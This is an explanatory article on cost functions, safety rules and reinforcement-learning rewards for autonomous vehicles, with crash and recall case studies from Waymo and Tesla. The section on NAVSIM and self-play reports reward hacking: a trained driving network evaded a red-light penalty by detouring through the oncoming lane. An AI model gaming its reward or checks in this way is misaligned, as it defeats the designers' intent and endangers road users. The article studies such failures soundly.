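Driving past 100 metres of parked vehicles at 17 mph instead of 25 takes 4.2 seconds longer. Suppose a child steps out once in 100,000 passes, and an impact at 13 mph causes a serious injury 5% of the time. A car that always drove at 25 mph would then seriously injure one child in every 2 million passes. Slowing down on all of those passes would add 8.4 million seconds, or about 97 days, of travel time. Under these assumptions, slowing down is worthwhile only if the designers give one serious injury more weight than 97 days of delay.

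If an hour of someone's time is worth $20, 97 days comes to about $47,000. Most people would put a far higher value on sparing a child a serious injury, so with these inputs the car should slow down. Other inputs give very different answers:

| Change to the example | Impact speed of a car travelling at 25 mph | Delay per serious injury prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 mph | 97 days |
| 8% of impacts cause serious injury, as in the adult formula | 13 mph | 61 days |
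| A child steps out once in 1,000 passes | 13 mph | 23 hours |
| A child steps out once in 100 million passes | 13 mph | 266 years |
| The brakes act after 1 second | 25 mph | 19 days |
| The child steps out 15 metres ahead | The car stops in time | No injury to prevent |

The chance that a child will appear makes the most difference and is the hardest to measure. It may be high outside a school at 8:30 am and close to zero on the same street at 3 am. A planner that used one average for both times would set the speed too high in the morning and needlessly low at night.

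With a one-second delay, even a car at 17 mph hits the child, at about 11 mph, so that row uses the adult formula for both speeds. The slower the car's reactions, the stronger the case for slowing down. Designers may therefore use a computer's quick reactions either to make the car safer at the same speed or to let it drive faster at the same risk.

A real planner can also choose from more than two speeds. At 22 mph, the car in the example could still just stop within 10 metres, and the delay would be only 1.2 seconds. Slowing from 25 to 22 mph is therefore worthwhile if the planner counts a serious injury as worse than about 28 days of delay. Slowing further, to 17 mph, makes sense only because the child might step out less than 10 metres ahead or the road might be slippery.

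The calculation also does not specify whose time counts. With three people in the car and three drivers behind it, the combined delay would be about 25 seconds, while an empty taxi on a quiet street would delay hardly anyone.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Estimating how often children step out is difficult, and engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules that does without such probabilities. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its best-known rule sets the minimum gap to the vehicle in front. The rule assumes that the front vehicle suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes at a rate it can guarantee. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least

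d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, *ρ* is the response time, *a* the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b_min* the braking it guarantees, and *b_max* the hardest braking the front vehicle could manage. (Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, corrects a small error in the original derivation.)

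People have to choose the last four of these values. Suppose two cars are travelling at 65 mph (29 metres a second), with *ρ* at half a second, *a* at 2 metres per second squared and *b_max* at 8. If the rear car is certain to brake at 4 metres per second squared or more, it must keep 75 metres back. If that minimum is 6, the gap shrinks to 37 metres. The longer gap is safer on a wet road or with worn tyres, but in busy traffic other drivers will keep moving into it, and the car will have to keep dropping back.

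*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the rules permit assertive driving but forbid aggressive driving. The boundary between the two depends on what a society accepts, so regulators in different countries could reasonably choose different values.

RSS also calls for caution where the car's view is blocked. To apply this to the parked vehicles, designers must decide whether to assume that a child could run out, and how close to the car. If they assume a child could appear 10 metres ahead, the car in the example may never exceed 22 mph there, however unlikely the event, but the rule sets no limit if they assume that no child will appear. Designers therefore still have to estimate risk to decide which events are reasonable to expect.

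Mobileye says that a car following the model "will never cause an accident" and expects such cars to be responsible for accidents 1,000 times less often than human drivers. But a car can obey every rule and still be in a crash for which the model blames someone else, and people can be hurt in that crash regardless of who is blamed. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* partly addresses this by requiring a car to do more than avoid blame. The car must also swerve around an object that suddenly appears, even across a lane line, if it can do so without causing another crash.

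Critics can also object that the guarantee depends on accurate measurements and on the chosen braking rates. Mobileye's mathematical case is strong. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that cars following the rule for travel in one lane do not collide. The proof also applies to computer code generated from the model. But it covers only cars that behave as the model assumes, so the guarantee no longer applies if the perception system fails to detect the vehicle in front or ice halves the available braking. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, cites a later version that takes uncertain perception into account.

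Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is most useful as a check on another planner's output, because it can reject a trajectory that leaves a dangerously small gap, however good the rest of it looks. It is little help in choosing among the trajectories that pass.

### Dividing risk among road users

A planner that minimises total harm may put most of the risk on one person. For example, passing a cyclist closely might be slightly safer overall than moving towards oncoming traffic, but the cyclist would bear nearly all the risk. Geisslinger and colleagues built their planner to account for who bears the risk.

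At every step, the planner samples many trajectories and estimates the risk to each road user from each one. A neural network predicts where everyone else will go, with a spread of uncertainty around the most likely path, and the planner calculates the probability of a collision from the overlap with the car's own path. It then estimates harm from the change in speed that a collision would cause. For road user A, hit by B, this is

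Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

where *m* is mass, *v* speed and *α* the angle between their directions. If a 2,000-kilogram car hits a stationary 70-kilogram pedestrian at 20 mph, the pedestrian's speed changes by 19 mph and the car's by less than 1 mph. The planner converts Δv into a probability of serious injury with a curve fitted to American crash data, and uses separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists.

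The cost of the risk combines four principles:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- *J_B* is the average risk to everyone involved.
- *J_E* is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
- *J_M* reflects the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- *J_R* reduces the weight given to the risk of people who are responsible for creating the danger.

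Minimizing average risk can conflict with distributing risk equally. For example, one trajectory might give the passenger, an oncoming driver and a cyclist risks of 1, 1 and 7 in 100,000, while another gives each of them a risk of 4 in 100,000. The first has a lower average risk, at 3 in 100,000, but the average difference between any two people's risks is 4 in 100,000, compared with zero for the second. If *w_B* is 1, the planner chooses the second trajectory whenever *w_E* is above 0.25.

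The equality term can also produce bad choices. With both weights at 1, and ignoring the other two terms, the planner would choose risks of 6, 6 and 6 over risks of 1, 1 and 7, doubling the total risk to reduce the cyclist's by one seventh.

The researchers compared the ethical planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the risk to its own car and a standard one that ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios from American, European and Chinese roads, giving the ethical planner's principles equal weight, and looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner kept the risk to its own car about as low as the selfish planner did, with much lower risks for other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The risk to pedestrians and cyclists fell by more than the risk to the car's occupants rose.

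The simulated crashes support this less clearly. Geisslinger and colleagues found that harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, which they attribute partly to the small number of crashes. The other simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility term, and the results do not test it.

The responsibility term is also the most troubling of the four. It gives less weight to the risk to someone who breaks a traffic rule, partly to discourage pedestrians from running in front of cars they expect to stop. The researchers deliberately give the planner no information about age, so it could apply the same discount to a nine-year-old who runs into the road away from a crossing. They never let the discount remove a person's risk from the calculation entirely, and they leave its size to further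 research and public debate.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) examines whose risk a planner should minimise. Its planner can switch between the perspectives of all the road users in a scene, whereas planners usually account for only the risk to their own car.

### What the German and European guidance asks for

Germany's ethics code for automated driving, which a government commission published in 2017, supports balancing risks. It forbids a car in an unavoidable accident from distinguishing between people by age, sex or physical condition. The code allows software to aim in general to reduce the number of injuries, but it forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing uninvolved people.

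An expert group of the European Commission made 20 recommendations in 2020. As Geisslinger and colleagues summarise them, the group treats dilemmas over whom to hit as the extreme case of everyday risk management, and finds that no single principle for distributing risk is enough. It wants pedestrians and cyclists to have protection similar to that of other road users.

This guidance rules out some inputs. A planner could predict injuries better if it estimated each pedestrian's age, because older people are more easily hurt. But it might then steer towards younger people. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) avoids this problem by holding age fixed and using only impact speed. Slowing down near children is different, because it lowers the risk to them without moving it to someone else. The way children behave is enough to justify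 slowing down, so the planner need not value their lives differently.

Neither document specifies how much weight a planner should give to speed relative to the risk of injury. Geisslinger and colleagues also leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk open, and argue that road users should settle them by social consensus. In practice, companies either choose these values directly or train networks whose decisions imply them, and they seldom publish the values.

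### Tesla's speed profiles and the school-zone petition

Tesla lets its customers make part of this choice. In late 2025, drivers using the supervised version of Full Self-Driving could pick a speed profile, from the cautious "Sloth" to "Mad Max", which makes the car drive faster and change lanes more often. Tesla has not published how a profile alters the network's decisions, but its effect resembles changing how heavily the planner penalizes delay.

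Suppose designers weigh one serious injury at 10 million seconds of delay. The car then slows from 25 to 17 mph beside the parked vehicles, because slowing is worthwhile whenever an injury counts for more than 8.4 million seconds. A profile that doubles the weight on delay lowers the injury figure to 5 million seconds, so the car stays at 25 mph. The person who picks that profile saves four seconds but increases the risk to a child on the pavement. Designers can avoid this by letting profiles affect only choices such as lane changes on an open road, or by setting a speed limit near hidden pedestrians that no profile can override.

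On 9 October 2026 NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that the petition covers 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles. The evidence so far is thin, consisting of one complaint and three social media videos, with no crashes or injuries. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition, and that granting it would start a formal defect investigation.

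The petition concerns the driverless system, not the profiles that owners choose. Even if the videos show speeding, they are not enough to determine the cause. The planner might give too little weight to the limit, or copy human drivers who ignore it. The car might also have failed to detect that the lower limit was in force, since many school zones apply only at certain hours or while a light flashes. A heavier penalty for speeding would not correct that detection failure.

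### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It then turned left with nobody on board and drove past five vehicles queued in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle and ran across the road in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries. This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report that does not yet give a probable cause.

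Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Waymo's NIEON model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NIEON estimates when a sober person watching the road would react to a threat.

If both drivers braked at 7 metres per second squared, the difference between impact speeds of 6 and 14 mph corresponds to the human braking about 0.3 seconds later. A computer could plausibly brake that much sooner. The adult injury formula gives a 3% chance of serious injury at 6 mph and 9% at 14 mph, although nobody has shown that it holds for a nine-year-old.

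Waymo's comparison begins when the girl appears, with the modelled human driver already travelling at 17 mph. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for some 30 years, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that this leaves out whether the car should have been driving more cautiously beforehand. He argues that a careful person would have allowed for children running out at drop-off time, and he told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that such a driver might also have taken another route. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and the agency is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious.

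A calculation supports Koopman. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6, so the square of its speed fell by 289 − 36 = 253. A car starting at 15 mph would need a drop of only 225 to stop, so with the same brakes, reaction time and distance, it would have stopped before reaching the girl. The margin is small and the published speeds are approximate, so this is not certain. Even if the car had not stopped, it would have arrived later, which might have let her get clear, since she had come from its left and was hit near its right headlight.

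The street had a 15 mph limit until about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact, where the limit rose to 25 mph, but the chance of a child running out did not fall there. A planner that used the posted limit as its measure of risk would have begun to speed up at that point, while one that estimated the risk from the queue of cars and the time of day would have had good reason to stay slow. The public reports do not show which kind of planner the Waymo had. It was going 8 mph below the limit, perhaps out of deliberate caution or perhaps because it was still accelerating after its turn.

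In Waymo's defence, many human drivers would have been going faster. A car travelling at the 25 mph limit, with the Waymo's reactions and the delay and braking of the earlier example, would have hit the girl at about 21 mph. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* also reports that, according to police, she crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard. A planner should expect children to cross in the wrong place outside a school, though where she crossed may affect legal responsibility.

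Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged. The video could show whether the car's sensors had any earlier sign of her, such as an opening door.

In June 2026 Waymo introduced ReD, a new model of a careful driver based on research with Delft University of Technology. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes that research. Waymo (2026) explains that NIEON estimates when a person would react, while ReD also simulates whether the person brakes or swerves, and can represent a driver who anticipates danger and avoids the conflict. Koopman asked for a comparison with such a driver, but Waymo's announcement gives no ReD result for the Santa Monica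 collision.

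## How rewards train driving behaviour

A planner with a cost function scores its options while the car is moving. In reinforcement learning, developers use a similar formula, called a reward, to train a network that then drives without it. The network learns by trial and error to earn higher rewards, almost always in a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody.

### The training loop

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving network in Gigaflow, a simulator they built at Apple. Their training repeats four steps:

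1. The simulator gives the network a description of the scene, including the car's speed and position in its lane, the nearby road, other road users and the next waypoint on the route.
2. The network gives each of 12 actions a probability, and the simulator draws one of them. Each action changes the car's forward and sideways acceleration.
3. The simulator moves everyone 0.3 seconds ahead and calculates the reward, with points for reaching a waypoint and penalties for collisions, leaving the road and so on.
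4. After collecting many such steps, an algorithm compares the result of each action with what a second network, the critic, had expected. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable, and the others less.

Most simulated driving is uneventful, like most recorded driving, so the critic predicts its results well. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discarded about 80% of the steps and kept those whose results the critic had predicted poorly, which more than doubled the speed of training.

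The algorithm aims for the highest expected total reward,

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

where *rₜ* is the reward at step *t* and *γ*, the discount factor, is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. This can make a car impatient. Suppose *γ* is 0.99 with ten steps a second, and a car at a red light is ten seconds' drive from a goal worth 10 points. If running the light costs 3 points, doing so at once is worth 3.7 − 3 = 0.7 points. Waiting ten seconds for green is worth 1.3 points, so the car waits. Waiting 30 seconds is worth only 0.2 points, so the car learns to run the light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoided this by limiting red lights in training to ten seconds, and found that the network still waited at longer ones in later tests.

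Engineers can change a car's next decision by raising the weight on harm in its planner's cost function. To change the trade-offs a trained network makes, they usually have to alter the reward and train again. They also cannot look up how the network balances delay against injury, because training has spread that trade-off across millions of parameters, so they have to infer it from how the car drives in tests.

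### Rewards that prefer a crash to staying parked

The reward formula is easier to inspect. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, analyses ten in detail, and presents eight checks for reward formulas. Four identify definite flaws: the formula rewards habits instead of results, ranks a worse drive above a better one, tolerates too much risk, or contains a loophole, which may become apparent only from how a trained network drives. The other four identify warning signs, namely missing terms, overlapping terms, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete published description.

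One way to check a reward is to compare its scores for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed this comparison gave the crash a higher score. In a 2019 reward by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, for example, a car driving at 5 metres a second earned about 5 points every tenth of a second and lost 10 points for a collision, so it could earn back the penalty with about a fifth of a second of driving.

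A 2018 reward by Isele and colleagues, for crossing an intersection, passed that check. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed a path of 20 metres that takes 4 seconds, and a time limit of 20 seconds. The three possible outcomes then score as follows:

- Successful crossing: (20 × −0.01) + 1 = 0.8
- Crash halfway: (10 × −0.01) − 10 = −10.1
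- Staying put: 100 × −0.01 = −1

If the car succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise crashes, driving scores the same as staying put when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

The solution is *p* = 0.835, so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one attempt in six, or once every 0.11 kilometres.

The strictest of the nine rewards would accept a crash every kilometre or so. Knox and colleagues estimate that even a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American crashes 2,000 times less often than that. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, according to figures that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite. For the intersection reward to demand that standard, its collision penalty would have to be roughly 75 million points instead of 10. (An intersection is more dangerous than an average stretch of road, so this comparison is somewhat harsh.)

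Researchers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. An untrained network crashes constantly, and if the penalty is too large, it learns not to move. *DriveMind* (2025) describes two systems whose reward was −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and reports that one of them settled at almost zero speed. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the network improves.

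The nine rewards also look less alarming in context, because they were for simulators, one of them for a racing game, and all nine rank a successful drive above a crash. A network that can drive safely therefore gets a higher reward for doing so than for crashing. The low penalties still matter when the car has to choose between a risky manoeuvre and waiting, as it often does in traffic.

Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded habits, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits usually accompany good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian at the kerb. All eight research teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Rewards tuned this way may fail in situations the team did not test. *A Review of Reward Functions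 for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that researchers still gave reward design too little attention.

### Adding a reward to imitation

Developers can avoid writing a complete reward by letting human recordings supply most of the behaviour. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, did this at Waymo with over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their network maximised

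E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ] + λ E[ log π(a | s) ]

The first term is the expected reward. The second is higher when the network gives a high probability, *π*, to the action *a* that the human took in situation *s*, and *λ* sets how much imitation counts. Both terms guide the network where recordings are plentiful, but in rare situations the reward provides most of the guidance.

The reward covered only collisions and leaving the road. The car began to lose points when it came within a metre of another vehicle, and lost one point at contact. A collision therefore scored −1 whatever its speed or the severity of any injury. That was only slightly worse than the −0.9 for passing 10 centimetres away.

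Lu and colleagues tested the networks on ten-second scenes. A run failed if the car hit something or left the road. These results are for networks trained on the most difficult tenth of the recordings:

| Training method | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from recordings | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
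| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, adding the reward cut failures by 38% compared with the better imitation method. Across all scenes, it did no better than imitation, whose small advantage was within the variation between training runs. The network trained with the reward also covered less distance, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. In a smaller experiment, a modest reward for progress restored much of the lost distance with little effect on safety.

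The other vehicles in these tests repeated their recorded movements whatever the self-driving car did. The researchers examined 40 failures of each method. In 15 of the combined method's failures, a recorded vehicle ran into the car after it had departed from the human driver's path, compared with 6 for imitation with practice. A real driver might have braked in some of those cases, so the test may understate the benefit of the reward.

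### Self-play

In self-play, other vehicles do react, because the network being trained controls them too. Gigaflow ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, from pedestrians to trucks. The network learned from all of them, without recordings of human driving. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one eight-processor machine. The researchers estimate a cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, which puts the full run at under $8,000.

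Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew new reward weights at random for each road user in each episode so that the network wouldn't learn to deal only with drivers like itself. The network received its own weights as input, but not those of other road users. Some simulated drivers became cautious, others tended to run red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. After training, the researchers could make the same network more willing to run a red light by lowering its red-light weight.

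This gives engineers back an adjustable setting, but its effect is hard to predict from the number alone. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, measured the effect in a similar system trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Reaching a waypoint earned 0.25 points, and hitting another vehicle at speed *v* (in metres a second) cost

C(1 + 0.1v)

where each driver's weight *C* was between 0 and 1. At 10 metres a second, a collision cost a driver with a weight of 1 as much as eight waypoints were worth. A driver with a weight of 0.1 lost less than the value of one waypoint. Drivers with weights below 0.1 took part in 49% of collisions, although only 19% of random pairs would include one. A similar weight on leaving the road had an effect only up to about 0.25. Above that, a heavier penalty made no difference.

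The Gigaflow network outscored the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. In a long simulation, it averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents, more than three times the average distance humans drive between police-reported crashes. But every road user in that simulation was a copy of the network with its reward weights set for safety. The network also received object positions directly, with only simple simulated noise, so the result does not show how it would drive with real sensors among real people.

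On one set of CARLA routes, Sisask and colleagues' network had a driving score of 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's. It was about a tenth of the size and trained on only 57 years of simulated driving, so scale may explain part of the gap. Its training simulator represented each red light as a line across the lane entering the intersection and penalised cars for crossing it. The network learned to avoid the penalty by driving around the end of the line, through the oncoming lane. The researchers watched 110 red-light violations, and about 16% were of this kind. Most of the rest arose because CARLA defines a violation differently from the training simulator.

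A further penalty for being in the intersection on red would probably close this loophole. However, Gigaflow seems to have used nearly the same rule, and its network rarely ran red lights, a difference Sisask and colleagues could not explain. Designers may therefore have to watch a trained network drive to find out which loopholes it uses.

Self-play can also produce customs that human drivers do not share. Sisask and colleagues ran 63 tests in which one car drove along a main road and another approached from a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the line changed the outcome only once. Copies of one network can avoid each other this way, but a human driver on the main road expects to go first.

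A little human driving data may correct this. *SPACeR* (2025) adds a reward for behaviour that is likely under a model of human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses recordings of human driving directly. For networks trained on 100 maps, half an hour of recordings cut the at-fault collision rate from 28.9% to 16.8% in tests with rule-based traffic. Three hours helped less, cutting the rate to 21.8%. More varied practice had a larger effect, with training on 50,000 maps and no human data bringing the rate down to 3.8%.

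Learning from camera images by reward alone takes far more practice than self-play with DAgger's expert corrections, which reached a driving score of 60 in about 3,000 times fewer steps in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026). Companies are adopting self-play too. The truck developer PlusAI says in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that it uses the method to prepare its trucks for rare combinations of events.

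### A benchmark score as a reward

Many researchers now train on the score by which others will judge their model. The most common choice comes from NAVSIM, the benchmark of four-second plans on which MOJITO's designers tested lidar. *NAVSIM* (2024) took its scoring function from a rule-based planner, so much the same formula has served as a planner's objective, a test and a training reward. The score is

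PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

with every term between 0 and 1:

- *NC* (no at-fault collision) drops to 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, with a softer penalty for hitting a stationary object.
- *DAC* (drivable-area compliance) drops to 0 if the car leaves the drivable area.
- *EP* (ego progress) is the car's progress along the route, relative to an estimate of the most it could safely make.
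- *TTC* (time to collision) penalises plans that come too close to a collision.
- *C* is comfort.

Because the safety factors multiply everything else, no amount of progress can compensate for a certain collision. The terms inside the brackets do trade off against one another:

| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Full progress, safe and comfortable | 1.00 |
| Half the progress, safe and comfortable | 0.79 |
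| No progress, safe and comfortable | 0.58 |
| Full progress and comfortable, but *TTC* = 0 | 0.58 |
| Causes a collision with another car | 0 |

A car that stays still therefore scores the same as one that makes full progress with a near miss.

Knox and colleagues' method also shows how much collision risk the score permits when a network is unsure what others will do. Suppose a cautious plan achieves 80% of the possible progress and scores 0.917, while a faster plan scores 1 if it avoids a collision and 0 if it doesn't. The faster plan has the higher expected score if its chance of a collision is below 8.3%, or one in 12. No passenger would accept that risk to travel slightly farther in four seconds. The weights may be reasonable for ranking models on a test, but they penalise collisions far too lightly for a training reward.

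The score also leaves things out. Other road users follow their recorded paths, and *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the test does not require the planner to replan as the scene develops. A plan that causes trouble in the fifth second can score full marks. *DriveFuture* (2026) notes that the score excludes collisions judged to be someone else's fault. The original formula had no term for traffic lights. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) sets out the second version, which multiplies the score by factors for obeying lights and driving in the right direction, and adds lane keeping and a second measure of comfort to the average.

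*Driving on Registers* (2026) uses the benchmark's score in training and keeps its default weights. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) trains on the benchmark's second version, with no human demonstrations. Its model scored 72.0 out of 100 when the reward included only the safety terms, and 82.4 when progress was added. Some of that gain was to be expected, because the test score also counts progress.

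*ExploreVLA* (Sheng et al., 2026) combined the score with a bonus for unfamiliar plans, which the model received only if the plan's score passed a safety threshold. Thresholds of up to 0.6 had little effect, because about 99% of the model's plans already scored higher. A threshold of 0.9 worked best. These results fit the arithmetic above, since even a plan to stay still scores 0.58.

*FlowR2A* (2026) states that it uses the score both to build its reward and to evaluate the result. A higher score then shows that training worked, but it cannot reveal a weakness that the formula omits. *HAD* (2026) warns that training on one combined number may lead to reward hacking, where a model raises its score in ways the designers did not intend. It therefore calculates a reward for each measure separately before combining them. The warning is plausible, but the detour around the red light in Tartu's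 simulator is much stronger evidence of reward hacking, because researchers observed it. A fair test of NAVSIM-trained models would have them drive in closed loop and count the failures that the score does not measure.

### Learned rewards and human ratings

Some qualities of good driving are hard to put in a formula, so developers also train models to judge them. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a vision-language model on 300,000 examples to score plans. One version of its reward combines the NAVSIM formula with the model's ratings of whether the car followed its route command and obeyed the law. Other learned rewards only imitate a formula. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes IRL-VLA, a system whose reward model learned from NAVSIM's second score. Such a model can make training easier, but it has no information about qualities the formula left out.

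The survey also covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's reactions train the reward model, which then trains the driving network. In a common version, people compare pairs of plans. The reward model gives plans A and B scores *r_A* and *r_B*, and training adjusts the scores to match the raters' choices through

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 90% of raters prefer passing a cyclist with 1.5 metres of space to passing with half a metre, the wider pass should score about 2.2 points higher. Nobody has to decide in advance how many points a metre of space should add. The survey mentions one system that used physical and physiological feedback instead.

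Ratings depend on who the raters are and what they can perceive. Knox and colleagues point out that late braking can frighten a passenger even when the car had the situation under control. A passenger may also enjoy a quick ride that frightened a cyclist, and a reward built only from passengers' ratings would then encourage such driving. Raters watching short clips may also see no difference between a plan that fails once in a thousand times and one that fails once in a million.

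Developers cannot fully verify a learned reward, because they would already need to know the right preferences. But they can run Knox and colleagues' simplest check, which is to have the model score a drive that ends in a crash and a car that stays parked, then compare the two scores.

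## When a system's goals conflict on the road

Even if every term in a cost function or reward is sensible, the system can make a bad decision when two terms conflict. The best public evidence comes from recalls and crash investigations. When a company recalls vehicles in the United States, it sends NHTSA a Part 573 report, which describes the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. NHTSA publishes the report, but the company writes it, so the reports on Waymo's recalls are Waymo's own account of events.

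### School buses

A car should usually move if it has stopped in the way of a bus trying to pull out, but it must stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's software had both goals, and in autumn 2025 it sometimes put clearing the way above staying stopped. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on because the software determined that they might be blocking the bus or another "priority vehicle", such as a public bus.

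The system already had the goal of not blocking priority vehicles before the fault appeared. Cars began to drive on in this way only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September.

A simple planner shows how a new prediction method can have this effect. The numbers here are illustrative, and Waymo has not published how its planner compares the two goals. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for blocking a bus that is trying to move and 6 for passing a bus with its lights flashing. If *q* is the predicted probability that the bus is trying to move, waiting has an expected penalty of 10*q*, so the car drives on when *q* is above 0.6. The car therefore waits if the old prediction method gives a stopped bus a *q* of 0.3, but drives on if a new method gives it 0.7, even though the penalties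 are the same.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an event in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove down the whole of its left side, passing the extended stop arm and children getting off. Waymo's filing dates the first known event to the same day, but it does not name the city and describes a car that slowed to 5 mph before driving on, so the two may or may not be the same event.

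Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and all the affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. In the example, any penalty above 10 for passing the bus would have the same effect, because *q* cannot exceed 1.

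The planner still depends on perception. Suppose the penalty for passing is now 12, but the perception system gives only a 50% probability that the bus's lights are flashing. If the planner multiplies the penalty by that probability, the penalty falls to 6, and the car again drives on when *q* is 0.7.

Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour from 25 September to 14 November, and of no collisions. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time. That is roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. The true rate of violations was probably higher, because police do not hear of every one, but a test drive of 100,000 miles on ordinary streets would probably still have missed the fault. Engineers could find it sooner by simulating many school-bus stops with the new prediction method and the existing planner running together.

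### Violations after the fix

In November 2025 the Austin school district sent Waymo a letter listing 19 incidents and asking it to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Government Technology reported that five of the incidents happened after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved in those five incidents may not yet have received the fix, because the rollout took until 17 November.

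On 24 November Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at those times and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service. By late January the district had documented 23 incidents, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that incidents had continued after the recall. At least one happened instead because a remote worker gave a wrong answer.

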